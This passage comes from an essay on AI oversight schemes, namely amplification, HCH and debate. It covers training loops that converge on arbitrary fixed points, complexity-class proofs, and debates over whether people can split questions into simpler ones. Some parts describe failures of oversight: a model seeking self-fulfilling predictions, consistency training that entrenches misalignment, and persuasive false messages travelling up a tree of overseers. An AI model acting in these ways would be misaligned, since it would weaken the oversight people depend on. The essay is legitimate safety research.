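When several answer sets are consistent, Hugh's rules don't determine which one results. The starting model probably does, since a table that starts with either "Bali in May" or "Alaska in July" keeps that answer.

The order of questions can matter just as much. If Hugh starts again from the mismatched "Bali" and "July" but revises one entry at a time, the result depends on which entry he revises first. If he revises the place first, he picks Alaska for July and settles there, because July is also the best week for Alaska. If he revises the week first, he settles on Bali in May. The person, the rules and the starting table are the same in both cases, and only the order of two lines in a training file differs.

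A neural network adds another influence, because training it on one question also shifts its answers to questions that it treats as similar. This is useful when it carries a good method over to new cases, but it also favours sets of answers that are easy to represent, and giving the same reply to every question is among the easiest.

The holiday example shows why it is hard to act on Hubinger's warning about the power of whatever selects the fixed point. An overseer who checked every step Hugh took in either the Alaska table or the Bali table would find no mistake. Anyone who could choose the starting weights or the order of the data could therefore steer the outcome without interfering with Hugh's reasoning. If nobody chooses, a random seed could determine the answer, even when the question is about economic policy.

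Experiments can partly show how long a starting model's influence lasts when nobody corrects it. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a low opinion of humanity, and then trained each generation on text from the one before. When every generation started from the same original weights, the trait usually faded or stayed about the same, though with enough data it could last for at least 20 generations. It grew in only 12 of 270 trials in which the models learned from free-form documents. It grew reliably when each generation inherited its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer that predecessor's responses. So M₀ can have a lasting influence even if its traits don't grow, and the outcome depends partly on whether each round trains from the latest weights or starts from the original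 ones.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

Unlike the correct label for a photograph in ordinary supervised learning, the target in amplification depends on the model's own answers, because it is the answer Hugh gives after reading them. Economists met the same problem with public forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to Grunberg and Modigliani, who asked in 1954 when a public prediction can still come true even though people react to it. If the outcome changes smoothly with the prediction, at least one possible prediction would come true if published, by the same argument that gave the self-negating question a consistent probability. There may be several such predictions, and the forecaster's choice among them then helps to decide what happens.

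Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, use the stock market as an example. Suppose traders act on a model's forecasts. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. If it had predicted a rise, that might have come true as well. A forecast of a fall can be hard to resist even for traders who understand this, since each of them is better off selling once they hear it.

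A model can have this influence without aiming for it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers training schemes that repeatedly fit a model to outcomes it helped cause, without rewarding it for changing them. Such schemes can still lead to a fixed point, and which one depends on the starting point and details of the procedure. The 2018 amplification experiments seem to be of this type, because the model learned to match its current targets and wasn't rewarded for making later ones easier.

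Hubinger and colleagues worry more about a model that takes its own influence into account. Such a model could search for self-fulfilling predictions and favor those that leave little to chance. They note that highly predictable worlds are not generally good, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. In amplification, the counterpart would be an answer that Hugh reliably repeats. This would be cousin_it's universal answer again, but now the model would have a reason to find it.

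They also consider a model that predicts other predictors and stops the recursion at some depth, where it relies on a prior guess. They don't think this is necessarily dangerous, but they find it worrying that nobody knows where the guess would come from. The guess plays the same role as M₀, but inside the model. One of their remedies is to ask what would happen if people had committed to ignoring the prediction. That may help with predicting share prices, but it is of little use in amplification, which requires Hugh to read the answers.

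### Later experiments with loops

Several recent training methods contain a loop by design. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the most common one. This is as if Hugh asked the machine his own question 32 times and returned the most common reply. Any answer that the machine gives every time is consistent, whether or not it is true.

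At its peak, the method roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on unseen competition problems, without using any correct answers in training. On the harder of the training sets, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's agreement with itself rose sharply. Ordinary training, without any brainwashing, had produced a universal answer: the collapsed model wrote a stretch of almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the problem.

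Using fixed labels from the original model, M₀, made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. This breaks the loop because the targets no longer change as the model trains, but M₀ then determines all of them. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out the mathematics for a single question with n possible answers. In one version of their model, training rewards each answer according to the chance that another sample agrees with it, while a second term of strength c pulls all the answers back towards equal probability. The outcome depends on c:

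- If c is below 1/n, the model commits itself to whichever answer was most likely at the start, from almost every starting point.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), the answers end up equally likely.
- In between, the starting probabilities decide.

With ten possible answers, the two limits are 0.1 and about 0.28. If one answer starts with 30% of the probability and the others share the rest equally, it takes over unless c is above about 0.23, whether or not it is correct. Hwang and Hwang also prove that a term which treats all answers alike preserves their order, so it can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but can't make it the most probable. In their test on mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among the samples but made a single sampled answer less accurate.

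Whether such a loop helps therefore depends on how often the most popular answer is right to begin with. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of problems with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, which is a problem for oversight because the hard problems are the ones that matter there. The paper proposes having an outside tool check the answers and weighting the votes accordingly. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports that when a chart-reading model learned from its own majority votes, its wrong answers became more entrenched on some types of chart where the majority was already wrong, notably scatter plots. The size of the effect varied with the set-up. The same pattern may extend beyond factual errors. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) finds that training a model to be consistent can either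 amplify or suppress bad behaviour, depending on the structure of the failure.

### Later experiments with simpler questions

Training does better when a source outside the model supplies correct answers to the easy questions. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, first used correct examples to teach a small network to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written backwards. In each later round, the network answered sums one digit longer, then trained on its own answers and the data from all earlier rounds. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

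Each round here makes the problems slightly harder without decomposing them, and the size of the increase matters. For multiplication, going straight from five-digit to six-digit numbers worked poorly, so the experimenters lengthened one number at a time. Even then, accuracy on six-digit multiplication was only 13.7% after seven rounds, because wrong answers in one round corrupted the next, which they call an "error avalanche". They fixed this by discarding suspiciously short answers and keeping only those on which at least four of five separately trained networks agreed. Agreement was a good sign that an answer was correct in this case, probably because the networks were working only slightly beyond what they had learned from correct examples.

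*LADDER* (2025) comes closer to recursive questioning. A language model that can't solve a problem writes simpler variants of it, then simpler variants of those, until it reaches some that it can solve reliably. It then works back up through the harder ones, learning from answers that pass a check. This raised a small model's accuracy on undergraduate integration problems from 1% to 82%. The variants are practice problems rather than parts of the original, so the model doesn't have to combine their answers, and consistency alone isn't enough for an answer to pass the check.

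*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of amplification itself. Its models answer the parts of a problem, a fixed rule joins the answers, and the models train on the result before moving on to larger problems. In one task, a network that can find its way through a single room learns routes through a chain of rooms. In another, a language model that knows individual text-processing commands learns to combine them into longer programs. After training on programs of at most four commands, it wrote programs of five and six. Models that trained on their own direct answers to the same programs made little progress.

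However, the starting model had a lasting effect. After twelve rounds, a network that solved 79.9% of single rooms at the start averaged 19.4% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 99.4% reached 80.9%. This is consistent with the induction proof, in which M₀'s influence disappears because Hugh answers the easiest questions himself. Here the network answered them, so its mistakes carried over into every longer route.

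Decomposition also produced wrong answers when the parts were solved reliably. To add long numbers, Shin and colleagues' rule cut them into blocks, added each block separately and wrote the results side by side. For 1160 + 2245 this gives 33 and 105, and so 33105, when the correct sum is 3405. A network trained on such labels improved somewhat at first and then got worse. It improved again when the training data left out sums that carried a digit from one block to the next, and it still learned to handle those sums in tests.

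Leaving out bad cases did not help with a third task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol. The rule split a string in two, found the longest run in each half, and kept the longer one, so it missed any run that crossed the join. For example, 01111 followed by 11200 contains six 1s in a row, but the rule finds only four. Excluding such strings from training removed the false labels but left the network with no examples of these longer runs. Its overall accuracy was high, but it was almost always wrong when the run across the join was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half. In this task, every chain of subquestions ended, so the errors came from the rule itself, and more rounds only trained the network to follow that rule more closely.

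## How hard a problem can be solved by always asking simpler questions?

In theory, a rule that allows only simpler subquestions barely limits which problems Hugh can solve. If each copy carries out one small step of a calculation and asks another copy for the rest, a long enough chain of copies can finish any calculation that a computer can finish. Which problems a version of amplification can solve depends on how much fits into one question and how long the chain can be.

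Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory computers need to solve them, lets us state this exactly. We need only four classes of yes-or-no problems. "Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³.

| Class | What a computer needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, for as long as it takes | Can the first player force a win in a board game with a move limit? |
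| EXP | Time up to 2 to the power of a polynomial | Does this program stop within 2ⁿ steps? |
| R (the decidable problems) | Any finite amount of time and memory | Is this statement about adding whole numbers true? |

Each class contains all the smaller ones. For a question 100 characters long, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A computer with polynomial memory can still run for an exponentially long time, because even a 100-bit counter passes through 2¹⁰⁰ values before it repeats.

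### What it means to reach a class

The usual convention comes from Irving and colleagues, who replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm. They gave the models unlimited computing power so that supervision was the only limit. They warned that the resulting theorems are "analogies only".

Hubinger extended the approach to other proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). Hugh can follow any polynomial-time instructions and consult the model M as he works. A proposal reaches a complexity class if, for each problem in that class, some instructions for Hugh make every optimal model answer correctly. In amplification, an optimal model is a fixed point, so Hubinger needs instructions that leave the correct answer as the only possible one. Hugh doesn't have to be able to check that answer. If he never consults the model, a perfect imitation of him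 reaches only P.

### A machine that stops after three steps

Hubinger's first proof shows that amplification reaches PSPACE. It uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol it is reading determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The run ends when the machine enters an accepting or rejecting state.

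Each question contains a complete snapshot of the machine, and Hugh has two instructions:

1. Given the original problem, ask about the machine's starting snapshot and pass on the answer.
2. Given a snapshot, work out the next step. If the machine accepts or rejects, report that. Otherwise, ask about the new snapshot and pass on the answer.

Take a machine that checks whether a row of 1s has an even length. It starts on the leftmost 1 in the state "even". At each 1 it moves right and switches between "even" and "odd". At a blank cell it accepts if the state is "even" and rejects if it is "odd". On the input 11, the chain of snapshots is:

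| State | Left of the head | Under the head | Right of the head | Steps left | What Hugh does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | nothing | 1 | 1 | 3 | Asks about the next snapshot |
| odd | 1 | 1 | nothing | 2 | Asks about the next snapshot |
| even | 11 | blank | nothing | 1 | Answers "accept" |

The copies above the third pass its answer back up unchanged. This resembles Vaniver's tower, where everyone passes the question on, except that each copy here does one step of work first.

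The number of steps left falls by one each time and cannot fall forever, so the decomposition is strict. Induction on that number, like the earlier induction on height, proves that the answer is right. Each copy also has to write out the tape, which takes polynomial time as long as the machine uses polynomial memory. This is why the proof covers PSPACE but no larger class.

The "steps left" column is not part of the questions. The second snapshot is as long as the first, and Hugh can't see that it is simpler. He can rely on the chain ending only because somebody chose a machine that halts. Suppose we change one rule so that the machine stays where it is when it reaches a blank in the state "even". The third question then leads back to itself, and both "accept" and "reject" are consistent answers.

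### How many rounds would this take?

The answer to a question of height h stops changing after h + 1 rounds of amplification. A machine with 100 two-symbol cells can pass through more than 2¹⁰⁰ snapshots before it stops, so this method could take more than 2¹⁰⁰ rounds.

Halving, which worked for repeated shuffles, works here too. Suppose Hugh is asked, "Which snapshot does the machine reach 2ᵏ steps after this one?" He asks for the snapshot after 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps, then asks the same question about the snapshot he gets back. The exponent k falls by one at each level, and at k = 0 Hugh works out the single step himself. A machine that has stopped stays as it is, so if the machine has ten states, k = 110 covers every run that ends, and the answer settles after about 110 rounds. This agrees with Irving and colleagues, who matched amplification to a standard description of PSPACE as polynomial-depth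 recursion.

The tree still contains more than 2¹¹⁰ copies if written out in full. Halving makes the number of rounds manageable, but after very few rounds the model has to answer correctly about an enormous variety of snapshots.

### Tapes too long to copy

A machine that runs for exponential time can fill an exponentially long tape, and Hugh cannot copy that into a question. In the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a reader sketched a way around this, and Hubinger soon published a full proof that amplification reaches EXP. Hugh asks about one small part of the computation at a time, using two kinds of question:

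- After i steps, what state is the machine in, and which symbol is under the head?
- After i steps, which symbol is j cells to the right of the head? (A negative j means to the left.)

Hugh can answer either question from a few facts about step i − 1. At step 0, he reads the answer off the starting tape. The numbers can be enormous but are short to write; for example, 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

In the three-step example, Hugh finds the state after step 3 by asking about step 2. The copy who gets that question learns that after step 1 the state was "odd" with a 1 under the head. In step 2 the machine therefore moves right and switches to "even", but the copy still needs the symbol it lands on. He asks what was one cell to the right of the head after step 1. The head moved right during step 1, so that cell was two to the right of the head at the start, where the tape is blank. After step 2 the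 machine is in the state "even" on a blank cell, so step 3 accepts.

To solve the original problem, Hugh calculates an upper limit on the number of steps and asks for the machine's state at that step. The chain of questions ends even if someone wrongly thought the machine would halt, because the step number i always counts down to zero.

The method relies heavily on a shared table of answers. A run of 100 steps involves only about 10,000 different questions, but if a new copy had to answer a question every time it came up, the tree would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ copies.

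The chains are also as long as the computation, so an exponentially long run takes exponentially many rounds. No way of halving the computation can avoid this in general unless PSPACE equals EXP, because a computer can evaluate a tree of polynomial depth one branch at a time, reusing its memory. Such trees can therefore only solve problems in PSPACE.

Hubinger proved the same results for two related proposals. In approval-based amplification, Hugh scores the model's answers instead of giving his own. If he works out the answer he would have given and scores the model by how close it came, the best possible model gives exactly his answers, and the fixed points are the same as before. In recursive reward modelling, one model learns to predict Hugh's scores and another learns to get high scores, and Hugh can consult the second model when scoring. When each task is a single action, he can use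 the same scoring rule. Both proposals can therefore solve problems in EXP if Hugh can measure closeness in polynomial time.

### Weak and strong HCH

All of this concerns weak HCH, in which questions and answers are ordinary text that each copy must be able to read and write in full. Strong HCH adds pointers to text stored elsewhere. Ought explains that pointers help with tasks such as sorting a million items, because Hugh could not read the whole list in the time he has. With a pointer to the list, he can open the part he needs, which may contain further pointers, or pass the whole list on without opening it.

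A Turing machine's tape can be stored using pointers, with each cell pointing to its neighbours. Hugh then needs to see only the cell under the head, so each step takes him the same time however long the tape grows. Ought notes that the system can therefore carry out any computation. In Hubinger's version of the proof, amplification with pointers reaches R, the class of problems that some always-halting machine can solve. The decreasing quantity is again the number of steps left, but now it can be any finite number.

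### Why no general test can tell which questions end

The PSPACE and R proofs assume that the machine halts. Alan Turing's 1936 argument, usually called the halting problem, shows that no program can always determine in advance, from Hugh's instructions and a question, whether it will.

Suppose somebody had such a program, called Test. Give Hugh these instructions, D: "The question will be a set of instructions. Use Test to find out whether the chain ends when Hugh follows those instructions on their own text. If it does, pass the question on unchanged. If it doesn't, answer 'done'." Now give D to Hugh as the question. If Test reports that the chain ends, Hugh passes the question on forever. If Test reports that it never ends, he answers at once. Test is wrong in both cases. (Test may be slow, but Hugh can spread its work over many copies.)

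We can still prove that a chain ends in many particular cases, such as adding by counting down. If questions have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so an endless chain must eventually repeat. For example, a machine with 10 states and 20 two-symbol cells has about 210 million possible snapshots, so any run longer than that is in a loop. Infinite deferral needs ever longer questions, or pointers to ever more text. "Is it worth the time to find that out?" can continue the series only because "that" stands for a description that gets longer at each step.

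### Counting down instead

Hugh can do without a test by giving every question a number and requiring each subquestion to have a smaller one. The EXP proof does this with i. Ought suggests a similar method, in which each person divides a budget of calls among the subquestions they ask. Either method guarantees that the decomposition ends, but somebody has to choose the starting number.

No program can calculate a large enough starting number for every machine that halts. If one could, we could run any machine for that many steps and know that it would never halt if it was still running, which would give us the impossible Test. So a general rule for setting counters must sometimes cut off a chain that would have finished. Ought hopes for a guarantee that some finite amount of computation is enough for any achievable answer. Such an amount can exist for each question even if no one can calculate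 it beforehand.

A more elaborate order, such as a countdown with two numbers, raises the limit without removing it. Suppose we fix an order and make Hugh answer "no" whenever his next subquestion doesn't rank lower. Every set of instructions then ends. If we number these sets, we can pose the problem "What is the opposite of the answer that set k gives to question k?" A computer can always solve this problem because every set ends, but no set on the list solves it, since set k gets question k wrong. Any order fixed in advance therefore leaves out some problem in R.

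### Do the proofs apply to real people and models?

One commenter on Hubinger's post objected that an optimal model in these proofs would have to solve problems outside P, which physical machines can't do. Nobody could then build the optimal model. The usual safety arguments are about optimal models, so they would imply nothing about the models people do build.

Another commenter replied that "P" stands in for what a person can do alone. On that reading, the first premise is that no machine can solve a problem that a person can't, which is much less plausible. Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal models don't automatically carry over to real ones, and thought the remedy was to look for guarantees that hold away from the optimum. A third view in the thread was that the proofs are still a useful check, because people reasonably trust a training method more if it at least works under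 ideal conditions.

In these constructions, being nearly optimal is much worse than being optimal. In the chain of snapshots, one wrong answer changes every answer above it. If each of 1,000 steps is right 99.9% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only about 37% of the time.

People also don't closely resemble polynomial-time algorithms. One commenter pointed out that he can solve small logic puzzles from a class thought to be far harder than P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, while Hugh has a fixed number of minutes. More recent work has begun to measure the overseer's effort. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how few bits of a debate a judge must inspect to decide it correctly.

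I think the assumption about Hugh's instructions is the most serious problem. The instructions contain the machine that solves the problem, so somebody must already know a method. Another commenter described a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It runs in constant time, but only someone who already has the proof can write it. Similarly, the theorems show that good instructions exist for every problem in a class, but not how Hugh could find them.

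### When a step needs human judgement

Nobody can write down in full the rule a person uses to decide whether a contract clause is fair, as they can for a Turing machine. Theorists represent such a judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same oracle. In June 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team argued that results about interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

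This excludes the famous theorem that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof turns logic into algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes x × y, which also has a value when x is 7 and y is 3. The verifier catches false claims by checking the algebra at random numbers such as these. A person can judge whether a clause is fair, but cannot answer when the input is 7. With two competing provers, as in debate, the verifier can solve any problem in PSPACE without the algebra.

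Hubinger's PSPACE proof for amplification also still holds when an oracle for human judgement is added. If a step calls for a judgement about the text on the tape, Hugh reads the text and gives his judgement, and the chain continues. In the EXP version, he must first collect the text cell by cell, which works if it is short enough for him to read. The institute's team treats relativising as necessary but not sufficient, because such an oracle captures the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the machine's.

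Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, asked when one prover might be enough. They cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. But Chen and colleagues found a single-prover method for robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements change.

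In one version, the model lists every judgement the computation needs, along with the answers it claims for them, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint that stops it from altering the list later. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed result if those answers are right. The overseer picks entries at random and asks a person to judge them. If the computation tolerates 1% of the answers being wrong, 200 checks are enough, even for a list of a million. When more than 1% are wrong, the checks find no errors at most about 13% of the time, and repeating the process lowers that chance. A second method needs just one query, but it makes a much stronger assumption about human judgement, that the oracle behaves like a low-degree polynomial.

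Many safety questions may not be robust. Chen and colleagues motivate their work with a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. One bad passage changes the verdict, so for a contract of 1,000 passages the method would need more than 2,000 checks, and reading the contract would be quicker. They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority view. But if five people judge each passage, three of the 5,000 judgements can still change the verdict, and the overseer needs more than 3,300 checks.

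The overseer in these protocols also has a full description of the computation and lacks only the time to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do without one. Hugh has this problem when somebody asks him about economic policy. He has no machine to run one step at a time, so he must work out the smaller questions himself.

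## Can people break open-ended questions into simpler ones?

In a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah distinguished two versions of the claim that people can solve problems by splitting them:

- The strong factored cognition hypothesis: for any question, a person can either answer it correctly unaided, or split it into subquestions and combine their answers into the right answer.
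- The weak factored cognition hypothesis: for any question with a correct answer, there is a tree of subquestions that supports that answer. A person can verify the answers at the ends of the branches directly, and can verify every other answer by assuming that the ones just below it are correct. They also never approve a wrong answer when the ones below it are right.

Only the strong version requires the person to find the tree. Suppose the question is which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 8,051. Anyone given the answer "83 and 97" can check it by adding 80 × 97 and 3 × 97. Hugh could find the pair himself by trying the prime numbers in order, and he would succeed on the 23rd. If the number had several hundred digits, he could still check a proposed pair with enough patience, but finding one by trying primes would take far too long.

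Amplification needs the strong version because its training data comes from a person choosing subquestions and combining the answers. HCH needs it for the same reason. Debate can work with the weak version because the AI debaters have to find the tree. Shah noted that the weak version might seem to imply the strong one, because Hugh could search through all possible trees until he found one he could verify. Whether that implication holds depends on how much computation Hugh is allowed.

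Read literally, neither version requires the questions to end. Hugh can meet the strong version perfectly by passing every question on unchanged and repeating the answer, because his answer is right whenever the one he receives is right. If the tree never ends, some of its branches have no end points, so a person has nothing to verify there. Both hypotheses must also require the tree to be finite, which for the strong version means that Hugh has to find subquestions that are really simpler.

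### Is there always a simpler case?

Shah, Hubinger and Demski disagreed about this condition in their 2020 discussion of market making. Hubinger thought that a person could, at least in theory, avoid circular arguments for any computable claim. His proofs about amplification partly support this, because Hugh can count down the steps of a machine that solves the problem if he is given one.

Shah replied that people wouldn't manage this in practice. He compared Hubinger's claim to saying that a person could in theory write down a perfect reward for an AI system, one that captured everything they wanted. He mainly argued that outside simple algorithmic problems, it usually won't be clear what the simpler case is.

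Demski suggested that Hugh may not need to enforce an order, as long as he finds arguments from simpler cases more persuasive. For example, the machine might give a wrong total for a list of numbers and defend it by subtracting from the total of a longer list. A competing argument might add the last number, 12, to the total of the others, 143, to get 155. Hugh should find the second argument more convincing, especially if he knows that a partly trained model makes fewer mistakes on short lists. Right answers would then "creep up" from short lists to long ones.

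This reply works well for sums. Demski conceded that it is much less natural where there is no obvious notion of a simpler case, which is the situation Shah was worried about. City planning has many questions of this kind. Whether to build a tram line depends on how many people will live near it, and that depends on whether the city builds the line. Neither question is plainly simpler than the other. Planners often avoid this circularity by assuming a fixed population forecast, but then they are answering a different question.

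Shah also doubted that loops would always do harm. There are usually many ways to argue for a true claim, and a wrong answer would have to survive all of them, so he thought it plausible that some argument would always break the loop in practice. Both he and Hubinger said they would like to see experiments.

### Harth's model of explanations

Rafael Harth tried to define precisely what makes a statement simpler in a sequence of posts also called *Factored Cognition*. He starts with a set of statements and assigns each a number for how difficult a particular person finds it to verify. He sets the scale so that the person can verify any statement with a difficulty of at most 1. He defines an explanation of a statement as a list of other statements and the claim that they imply it.

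The statements then fall into levels. Level 0 contains everything the person can verify directly, and each higher level adds the statements that have an explanation made up entirely of statements from the level below. Harth proves that an idealised debate, in which both debaters are as capable as possible and the first one is honest, can establish an answer exactly when the answer belongs to one of these levels.

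His example is an exercise in linear algebra. Most people couldn't follow the full proof, but he splits it into seven claims, one of which is that x² + x + 1 = (x + ½)² + ¾. A judge who has to check only that claim needs only school algebra.

A statement's level, like the height of a question, falls with every step of a suitable explanation, but the difficulty score can rise. The explanation of a statement of difficulty 5 may include a statement of difficulty 8, as long as the harder statement has a good explanation of its own. However, Hugh can't tell a statement's level just by reading it. To know that it belongs to level 3, he needs an explanation of it, and finding explanations is the task he wanted help with.

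Harth could not produce a similar theorem for HCH. The person in HCH chooses the subquestions and does all the thinking in between, and Harth argues that nothing remains to formalise if a model leaves that out. His version of the hypothesis for HCH is only that HCH can solve every question in a given set. He concludes that a single factored cognition hypothesis for both methods makes little sense.

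He also asked how solving a subproblem differs from just making progress, and answered that the difference lies in the length of the result that the rest of the work needs. After thinking about a chess position for an hour, a player may have dozens of half-connected ideas that she can't easily summarise. If she investigates one move instead, the whole result may be that the move is terrible. A good split hides complexity in this way. When a company divides a program of 900,000 lines among three teams, each team needs only a short description of how the other parts behave.

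One reader gave a counterexample in which two subproblems have long answers but a simple rule combines them. Harth replied that the final answer is equally long in that case and that a different split would keep the pieces shorter, though he admitted the post might not be quite right. Another reader thought useful ways of splitting depend entirely on the problem. A pizza chain can easily divide its ordering app into iPhone and Android versions, but if the two teams really work separately, the second can't reuse the first's design work.

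In HCH, one person always has to solve a problem using the answers to its subproblems, and Harth points out that this step by definition can't be split. He suggests measuring how hard it is to solve a problem with the help of an assistant who can solve slightly easier ones. If solving problems this way gets harder as the problems do, then at some level of difficulty the person will run out of time even if every answer they receive is perfect.

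### Why an hour may not be enough

Harth thinks that people already factor problems when they think alone. To compute 12 × 17, most people find 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, then add 170 and 34. So if someone who thinks for a hundred years can solve more problems than an HCH tree of people with an hour each, the cause must be something other than splitting the problem, and he names two such causes.

The first is that each person in the tree can switch only a limited number of times between asking and answering. Good questions usually come from earlier answers. Harth models this by supposing that each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c, so understanding after t questions is proportional to (1 + c)ᵗ. If c is 10% and Hugh asks 60 questions in his hour, his understanding grows about 300-fold. Somebody who works alone and gains only a thousandth as much from each question overtakes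 him after about 57,000 questions, which is easy to do in a hundred years.

Harth sees no reason to expect a good reply if Hugh asks the machine which question to ask next, because finding the perfect questions may be about as hard as solving the problem. He compares this to being stuck, when people want a new angle more than an answer to any particular subquestion. His own sequence changed so much as he wrote it that little of the original plan was left.

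The second cause is that everything has to pass between people as text. A thousand hours of work reach Hugh as one message. He can't learn a skill that takes hundreds of examples, and the people below him may leave out a discovery because they don't know it matters higher up. Asking for advice late in the process is also difficult, since Hugh first has to describe everything he has found out.

Harth tentatively concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent unless it used brute force, which he ruled out because no trained model could imitate it. He gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show people who didn't know a subject, and had at most 30 minutes each, solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook. Before writing the sequence, he would have said between 50% and 60%.

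Shah disagreed about brute force and thought trying enormous numbers of possible splits might work, because he didn't expect reasoning on a very large scale to resemble one person's thinking. A tree in which everyone asks two subquestions has about 10³⁰ people after 99 levels, and perfect distillation would need only about 99 rounds to approximate it. He thought the process would still be reasonable if imperfect distillation made it a hundred times slower.

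That reply addresses the amount of work required better than it addresses learning. A model could learn the combined answers for repeated shuffling, but for "Which of these billion ways of splitting the problem is best?", there may be no pattern that is easier to learn than the original problem is to solve.

### Knowledge that nobody asks for

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objects that understanding doesn't work by answering requests. He pictures the mind as a huge collection of small routines, most of them idle, each checking for situations where it applies. For example, a programmer may believe that Python code runs the same way on Windows and on a Mac. This is false in places, but the belief is safe for her because seeing a file path or window-drawing code brings to mind other things she knows.

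Byrnes compares this to a staff meeting where someone sits quietly until a colleague proposes an idea she tried last week, then speaks up to say it failed. In factored cognition, he writes, it is as if she presents a report and leaves before the idea comes up. The same mistake could happen in the holiday example. A copy who looks up delivery times for passports may know that some countries turn away visitors whose passports expire within six months, but not mention it because he was asked only about delivery.

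Hugh could add "Is there anything I have forgotten?" to his list. The copy who receives it would need to know the whole situation to answer well, which defeats the purpose of small, separate questions. He might also wonder whether he too has forgotten something and ask another copy the same question, which starts an infinite deferral.

Harth had come to similar conclusions by a different route. He replied that Byrnes had found a problem but hadn't shown that nobody can solve it. Byrnes agreed, and described himself as only "cautiously pessimistic". Another reader of Harth's posts suggested that a worker could think for an hour and then pass on a description of everything they had found. This would preserve more of the knowledge that nobody had asked for, but the reader thought it would probably be inefficient, because somebody then has to read it all.

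### The comparison with real organisations

The most sweeping case against splitting problems is a 2022 post by John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, who described it as a deliberately one-sided rant. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy. Real bureaucracies work badly even though, in his view, most people in them are decent and trying to help. He blames a shortage of people who can coordinate the work and define the boundaries between its parts, and he expects a tree of copies to have the same shortage.

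He also points to partnerships between people who know different things, such as a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows the law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. He says he has seen the same with product designers and programmers. A general solution to this problem would be worth a lot of money, but nobody has found one.

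Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets split some work very well. But he argues that oversight by amplification only works if nearly every problem can be split, including all the subproblems of making AI safe, and that one exception could spoil the result.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these discussions, replied that the comparison ignores what is different about copies. Economic theories of why firms are inefficient mostly assume that people have different interests, but copies of one person share the same goals. HCH also has unlimited free labour to use for coordination.

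Wentworth answered that people who share goals may still not know what to do. Prices, for instance, carry information about costs that would be useful even if everyone wanted the same thing. One reader supported him with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted each other completely, but spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaways and walks. They saved most of that time by letting everyone do as they liked, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on.

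Wentworth also described a way for trees of well-meaning people to go wrong. Somebody far down the tree might ignore his question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each person passes it up, whether or not it is true. An exponentially large tree produces many such messages, and the ones that reach the top are those that people find hardest to leave out. Strict decomposition doesn't prevent these messages because they don't need a loop, just as a universal answer that one of the copies composes himself doesn't need one.

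Shah replied that an AI developer who uses one model for every position has to teach it a method of working together only once, whereas a company has to teach every employee. The developer can therefore use a much more elaborate method. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if so much depends on such methods, they should be more central to the proposals and somebody should test them on people soon. He did not accept that size itself would help, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

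After this exchange, Shah's point about training remains the best reason to discount evidence from offices. It is also a reason to be cautious about experiments with people, because a few dozen volunteers have little time to invent and practise a good method.

### Experiments with time limits

Ought ran the main experiments on whether people can work this way, and found that they can for formal tasks. Ought (2018) reported that its engineer Derek Elkins worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which one can write any computation. For each, he answered "What does this expression evaluate to?" by asking smaller questions, and the software recorded his steps. The software could then reuse these steps to evaluate any other expression without his help. Because the evaluation of some expressions never finishes, his way of splitting questions sometimes goes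 on forever even though it is correct.

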